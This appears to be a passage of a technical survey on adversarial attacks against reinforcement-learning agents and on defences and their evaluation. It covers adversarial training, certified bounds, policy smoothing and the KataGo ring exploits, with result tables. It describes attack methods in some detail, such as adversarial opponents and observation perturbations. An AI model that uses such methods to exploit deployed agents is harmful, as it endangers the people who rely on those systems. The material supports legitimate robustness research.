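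Which method looks better depends on how the tester measures coverage. Testers usually report the share of answers above a harmfulness threshold and the diversity of the prompts. They measure diversity of wording by counting the word sequences that prompts have in common, and diversity of meaning by converting each prompt to a vector and averaging the distances between all pairs.

A method can have a high average distance between its successful prompts even if it has found few kinds of failure. Suppose one method finds 50 prompts on each of two very different subjects, with a distance of 0.9 between subjects and almost none within them. Its average is about 0.45. Another method finds ten prompts on each of ten related subjects, with a distance of 0.4 between subjects and again almost none within them. Its average is lower, about 0.36, although it has found five times as many kinds of failure.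 Grouping the successful prompts by subject and counting the groups would show this difference.

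## Defences and whether they survive a new attacker

A developer who discovers an adversarial policy can train the victim against it. To find out whether this helped, the developer has to train a new attacker against the retrained victim. Let $\pi'_\nu$ be the retrained victim, $\hat\pi_\alpha$ the old attacker and $v$ the victim's expected result. Then

$$v(\pi'_\nu, \hat\pi_\alpha)\ \geq\ \min_{\pi_\alpha} v(\pi'_\nu, \pi_\alpha).$$

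Replaying the old attacker measures how the defended victim performs against that attacker, but the victim's safety depends on how it performs against the worst possible attacker. The two can differ greatly because the old attacker learned to exploit the victim's policy before the defence changed it. A new attacker may not find the worst case either, but its training at least searches for the weaknesses that remain.

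### Fine-tuning the runner

In You Shall Not Pass, Gleave and colleagues continued the runner's training against the adversary that lies on the ground, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. However, the runner lost much of its skill against a normal blocker. A second runner, trained against either the adversary or the normal blocker at random in each game, lost much less. The normal blocker won 57% of games against it, compared with 48% against the original runner.

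Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary against each runner. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had. Like the first adversary, they lay on the ground, but they tripped the runner, whereas the first had made it fall without touching it.

The new adversaries beat the original runner too, so fine-tuning probably did not create the weakness to tripping. The first attacker had found a different weakness. The defence did not lower a new attacker's win rate, but Gleave and colleagues still consider it promising because the attacker could no longer win just by confusing the runner. They suggest continually adding new attackers to a pool and training against each for a long time.

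Later papers on opponent attacks differ on whether retraining protects a victim against new attackers. *Imitating Opponent to Win* (2022) reports that retraining a victim against its attackers also made it substantially more resilient to attackers from other algorithms. This is a strong result only if those other attackers trained against the retrained victim. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the robustness that victims gained from retraining against three fixed attackers collapsed when the attackers trained again and their number changed.

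### Training against false observations

An observation attacker is limited to the small set $\mathcal{B}(s)$ of states around the true state $s$, so a developer can prepare the victim for the whole set. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) describes the main methods in a common notation.

SA, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the victim to respond smoothly. It adds a penalty to PPO's loss for the largest change in behaviour that any permitted observation could cause:

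$$L_{\text{SA}} = \max_{\hat s \in \mathcal{B}(s)} D\left(\pi(\cdot \mid s),\ \pi(\cdot \mid \hat s)\right),$$

where $D$ measures the difference between two distributions. Suppose the policy is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 and $D$ is the KL divergence. If an attacker can shift the average action by 0.1, the penalty is 0.125. If it can shift the action by 0.2, the penalty is 0.5.

Two other methods, RADIAL and WocaR, compute bounds on the actions that an attacker could provoke. The simplest way is interval bound propagation, which passes a range of values through each layer of the network instead of a single number. For example, if a network computes $2x_1 - 3x_2$ and the attacker can change each input by 0.1, the output can change by at most 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.5. The true output always lies within the computed range, but the range can be wider than necessary. If one layer copies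 $x$ into two units and the next subtracts one from the other, the true output is always 0, but the computed range is −0.2 to 0.2.

RADIAL uses the bounds to train on a pessimistic version of PPO's objective. It assumes that the attacker makes good actions as unlikely, and bad actions as likely, as the bounds allow. Suppose the victim took action 0.45 and an attacker could move its average action anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. If the action was good, RADIAL calculates its probability as if the average were 0.7, the point furthest from 0.45. If the action was bad, RADIAL uses an average of 0.45.

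SA and RADIAL work one step at a time and do not estimate how much reward the victim would lose later. Zhang and colleagues developed ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries) because a smooth network can still have a fragile policy, as in their gridworld. ATLA trains an SA-RL adversary against the current victim, then trains the victim against that adversary, and repeats. Earlier adversarial training mostly used gradient attacks, which were too weak to prepare a victim for a learned attacker. Zhang and colleagues also gave some victims a recurrent network, since memory can help against false observations. ATLA-SA combines this network with alternating training and the smoothness penalty.

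Training a second agent roughly doubles the computation. WocaR avoids the extra play by training a network $\underline{Q}$ to estimate the victim's worst-case value. At each step, the network learns to predict

$$r_t + \gamma \min_{\hat a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}(s_{t+1})} \underline{Q}(s_{t+1}, \hat a),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_{\text{adv}}$ contains the actions that an attacker could provoke, according to the bounds. The victim then learns to prefer actions with a high worst-case value. WocaR also applies the smoothness penalty, with more weight in states where a wrong action would be costly. If the victim's value is 100 in two states but the worst action would reduce it to 20 in one and 95 in the other, the weights are 80 and 5. According to Andam and colleagues, existing code for WocaR leaves these weights out.

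### IMAP against defended robots

Zheng and colleagues trained new attackers against robots that other groups had defended with these methods. The table shows each robot's average reward without an attack, followed by its lowest average reward when attacked by SA-RL or by IMAP with any of its four exploration terms.

| Victim's training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
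| PPO only | 3167 → 80 | 4472 → 895 | 7117 → 0 | 5687 → 188 |
| ATLA | 2559 → 639 | 3138 → 991 | 5417 → 1696 | 4894 → 0 |
| SA | 3705 → 1282 | 4487 → 3072 | 3632 → 2984 | 4292 → 2643 |
| ATLA-SA | 3291 → 1536 | 3842 → 2868 | 6157 → 4170 | 5359 → 2611 |
| RADIAL | 3740 → 1622 | 5251 → 4376 | 4724 → 1641 | not tested |
| WocaR | 3616 → 1646 | 4156 → 2740 | 6032 → 3734 | not tested |

Most of the defences preserved far more reward than ordinary training did, so Zheng and colleagues undersell them in concluding that IMAP successfully evades both adversarial training and smoothness methods. For example, the Walker2d agent trained with RADIAL kept 83% of its reward under the strongest attack. ATLA alone was the weakest defence on three of the four robots, and the Ant agent trained with it lost all its reward.

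WocaR was the state-of-the-art defence, and Zheng and colleagues highlight that IMAP reduced the rewards of robots trained with it by 54.58% on Hopper, 34.07% on Walker2d and 38.10% on HalfCheetah, although their own scores give 54.48% for Hopper. Without SA-RL's results for comparison, these figures overstate the exploration terms' contribution. The next table shows the share of reward that each attack removed from the WocaR robots.

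| Robot | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 48.8% | 40.8% | 54.5% | 19.3% | 49.3% |
| Walker2d | 30.9% | 23.5% | 30.8% | 34.1% | 31.2% |
| HalfCheetah | 29.4% | 38.1% | 33.3% | 20.7% | 21.1% |

SA-RL alone caused most of the damage. The best of the four IMAP attacks added 3 to 9 percentage points, and selecting the best one favours IMAP in this comparison.

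A different exploration term worked best on each robot, even with the same defence. A tester who tried only the risk term on the WocaR Hopper would have estimated its loss at 19% instead of 54%. Policy coverage was the strongest of the four terms against 13 of the 18 defended robots, so it is a sensible term to try first. However, a defence that resists it may still fail against another term.

Zheng and colleagues illustrate IMAP's advantage with a Walker2d robot trained with WocaR, which had learned to crouch for stability. SA-RL fails to slow it down or knock it over, while IMAP makes it lean forward and fall. The attacks differ much less on average, with SA-RL removing 31% of this robot's reward and the best IMAP attack removing 34%.

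### Hundreds of attackers for each defence

Attack settings can matter as much as the choice of exploration term. Andam and colleagues trained 2,328 learned attackers against each agent, while most earlier work used 30 to 200. Of these 2,328, 600 used SA-RL with the victim's reward. The others used robust Sarsa or PA-AD, which picks a harmful action and then uses the victim's gradients to find an observation that makes the victim take it.

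The strongest 5% of 432 PA-AD settings overlapped little across six defences. An attacker tuned against one defence may therefore fail against another because its settings are wrong, making the second defence look stronger than it is. Random search over settings came close to the full grid search as the number of trials grew, so a tester with less computing time can still find reasonably strong settings.

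Some defences that had looked solid did badly in these tests. The strongest SA-RL attacker reduced a WocaR HalfCheetah's reward from 5,666 to −89 and an SA Walker2d's from 6,129 to 401. Andam and colleagues trained their own agents for 2 million steps rather than using the ones Zheng and colleagues attacked. They also tested each method separately, so their WocaR agents did not have the smoothness penalty. The results show how damaging an attack found by a large search can be, but they don't prove that the published WocaR agents are equally fragile.

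Their own defence, Advis, estimates the victim's return under attack from ordinary play. It weights the return of each recorded episode by

$$\prod_t \frac{\pi^{\text{wc}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is the policy that collected the data and $\pi^{\text{wc}}$ gives the same worst-case probabilities that RADIAL uses. If an attacker could halve the probability of each of three actions, the weight would be 1/8. Over a long episode the product can shrink to almost nothing or become enormous, so Advis uses short stretches of play and increases the attacker's budget gradually.

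Advis had the highest worst-case reward on all three robots, at 4,111 on HalfCheetah, 1,569 on Hopper and 2,155 on Walker2d. These scores are probably somewhat too high for every method, because Andam and colleagues used the same attackers to choose each method's training settings and to measure its final score.

### The cost to ordinary performance

A developer may reject a defence that lowers the victim's reward when there is no attack. Without an attack, the Hopper's reward was 2,600 with Advis, compared with 3,555 with SA. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off by comparing ordinary PPO with a version that trains against the strongest attacker it can find. The table gives the reward without an attack, followed by the lowest reward across six attacks. The last column gives the results for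 the paper's proposed remedy.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Training against the strongest attacker | BAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3081 → 79 | 2101 → 1001 | 3684 → 1340 |
| Walker2d | 4662 → 336 | 2095 → 1270 | 4732 → 2699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5048 → −213 | 1412 → 1079 | 4837 → 3181 |
| Ant | 5381 → −3107 | 1709 → 1648 | 5024 → 2825 |

Training against the strongest attacker made every robot more robust but reduced its ordinary reward by 32% to 72%. The Ant lost almost no reward under attack, largely because its reward was already low.

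Li and colleagues argue that this loss of performance comes from the training process. If no permitted perturbation changes which action is best, one policy can be optimal both with and without an attacker. But PPO improves a policy in small steps, and a strong attacker sharply lowers the score of any fragile policy. The victim can then get stuck at a robust but poor policy because every path to a better one goes through fragile ones. In a two-state example, training got stuck this way from about a third of starting policies.

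BAR-PPO trains the victim against a gentler attacker, which tries to change the victim's behaviour as much as possible instead of minimising its reward. It also mixes in ordinary PPO training. The results suggest that much of the loss in performance is avoidable, since BAR-PPO matched or beat ordinary PPO on two robots and came within 7% on the others. The Hopper agent trained with BAR-PPO still lost 64% of its reward under the strongest attack.

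The theoretical argument doesn't cover every task. In the gridworld of Zhang and colleagues, a false position changes which action looks best, so robustness may require some loss of performance even with perfect training.

### What the guarantees assume

Unlike a test against trained attackers, a mathematical guarantee covers every attacker that satisfies its assumptions.

Interval bounds provide one such guarantee. Certified and set-based training methods pass the set of possible observations through the network and train it to keep the resulting range of actions small. The bounds hold even if the attacker knows the weights. But they assume a small, fixed limit on each perturbation, and they cover the victim's next action, not its total reward. WocaR extends them to future rewards with a learned value network, but errors in that network break the guarantee. The bounds also offer little protection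 against an adversarial opponent, because an opposing robot that lies down changes the victim's observation by far more than the assumed limit.

A second approach, which *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) develops, adds random noise to what the victim observes so that it hides the attacker's changes. A simple calculation shows what this can guarantee. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the attacker chooses each change $\delta_t$ before seeing that step's noise. If the changes satisfy $\sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2 \leq B^2$ over an episode, the attacker can lower the victim's probability of success by at most

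$$\frac{B}{2\sigma}.$$

This bound holds for any attacker, including one that adapts during the episode. But the budget covers the whole episode, while the attacker in SA-RL gets a fresh budget at every step. On Hopper, that attacker can change 11 numbers by 0.075 each at every step, which gives $B \approx 7.9$ over 1,000 steps. Limiting the loss to 10 percentage points would require noise with a standard deviation of about 39, more than 500 times the attacker's limit on each number, which would leave the robot effectively blind. Zheng and colleagues left smoothing out of their tests, partly because noise can hurt the victim's normal performance.

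A guarantee against opponents has to come from game theory, and *Rethinking Adversarial Policies* (2023) proposes a provable defence of this kind. Rock-paper-scissors shows why it matters how the victim retrains. If the victim always plays rock, an attacker learns paper. The victim then retrains and switches to scissors, and the next attacker learns rock. Each time, the victim beats the attacker it retrained against but loses to the next one. If each player instead responds to the average of the other's past moves, both averages approach an equal mix of the three moves, which no attacker can exploit.

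This convergence holds in finite zero-sum games if both players find exact best responses, and it applies to the victim's average policy, not its latest one. A neural network trained with PPO doesn't reliably meet either condition. The outlook is worse for defences against observation attacks, because of McMahan and colleagues' NP-hardness result.

### Attack and defence in Go

The longest public contest between attackers and defenders concerns KataGo, an open-source program that plays Go far better than any human. Wang, Gleave and colleagues began it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) with an attacker that could feed any board position to KataGo's network and read the output, but could not see the weights or gradients. They call this gray-box access, and it gives the attacker more than black-box access would.

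Before each move, both in training and in the actual games, the attacker looked ahead using its own network to choose its moves and KataGo's network to predict the replies. It needed no surrogate model because it could query KataGo's network directly. It trained first against earlier, weaker versions of KataGo, which the developer had published.

The first attacker was trained with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo and won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result. Against this defence, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games.

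A new attacker found a much more serious weakness. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before the capture. Amateur players beat this attacker easily, but it won 95.7% of games against KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough for superhuman play. It still won 72% against an undefended KataGo that examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

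Someone who knew the weakness could exploit it without any access to KataGo's network. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from game records and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo bot on a public server.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. By May 2023, the old attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. After further training against the new versions, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

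In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) used the same gray-box access to attack later versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained a victim and an attacker in turns for nine rounds, with the victim playing 18% of its games against the latest attacker. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in local patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The table shows how attackers trained against each defence performed.

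| Defence | What the new attacker exploited | Positions the victim examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on early passing | Rings | 4,096 | 95.7% |
| Ring positions in training, to May 2023 | Rings | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Rings | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to December 2023 | Giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More positions, to May 2024 | Larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
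| Nine rounds of alternating training | Rings with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds, attacker from outside the rounds | Long rings | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Rings in crowded positions | 65,536 | 78% |

No defence withstood a new attacker. The transformer was also vulnerable, so convolutional networks are not the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program can settle on a faulty way of judging groups because its only opponent has the same fault.

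### Whether repeated training closes the gaps

One view of these results is that developers have not trained against enough attackers. Defending against any fixed attack took little compute, so training against a large and varied enough collection might leave no weakness for a new attacker to find. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more adversarial training could raise the compute needed to exploit KataGo beyond what is practical. The other view is that each round of training only replaces one weakness with another.

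The nine-round experiment is the best test of the two views, and on the whole it supports the second. The final victim could beat all eight earlier attackers, so unlike the fine-tuned runner, it had not forgotten what it had learned. But it had not learned the general principle. The attackers all used rings that differed in size, position and the stones inside, and a human would find these differences easy to handle. If a victim has to learn each variation separately, it could need an enormous number of rounds.

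The victim became harder to attack when it searched deeply. The ninth attacker won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move, but it had built on the eight before it, which a real attacker would not have. The outside attacker, which started from an early version of the original attacker, won 81% of games when the victim examined 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096, where its progress stalled after about 1,400 GPU-days of training. With less search, the defence gave almost no protection. At 256 positions, the outside attacker reached a 60% win rate after 500 GPU-days, less training than the original attacker had needed to beat the undefended program.

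Defending also takes more computation than attacking. In the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training the victims. A developer has to run every round, while an outsider only has to beat the final version, which the outside attacker did with less than 5% of the computation used to train the victim. Tseng and colleagues therefore want ways to generate varied attacks with less computation. They also suggest methods that train against a population of strategies, which come closer to the averaging that works in rock-paper-scissors.

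In a more recent experiment, *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026), coding agents running on Claude replaced the learned policies. Over eight generations, they wrote attacks and defences for the software of a simulated car and a simulated humanoid. Some defences worked, but some attacks kept succeeding. On the humanoid, the attackers began to target the new defence in the fifth and sixth generations. This is an example of a defence becoming a target, but one run per robot gives little evidence of how often that happens.

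Tseng and colleagues also suggest letting the victim keep updating while an attacker probes it, which would deny the attacker a fixed target. But a developer cannot fully test a victim that keeps changing, and the victim could learn something harmful from its attackers.
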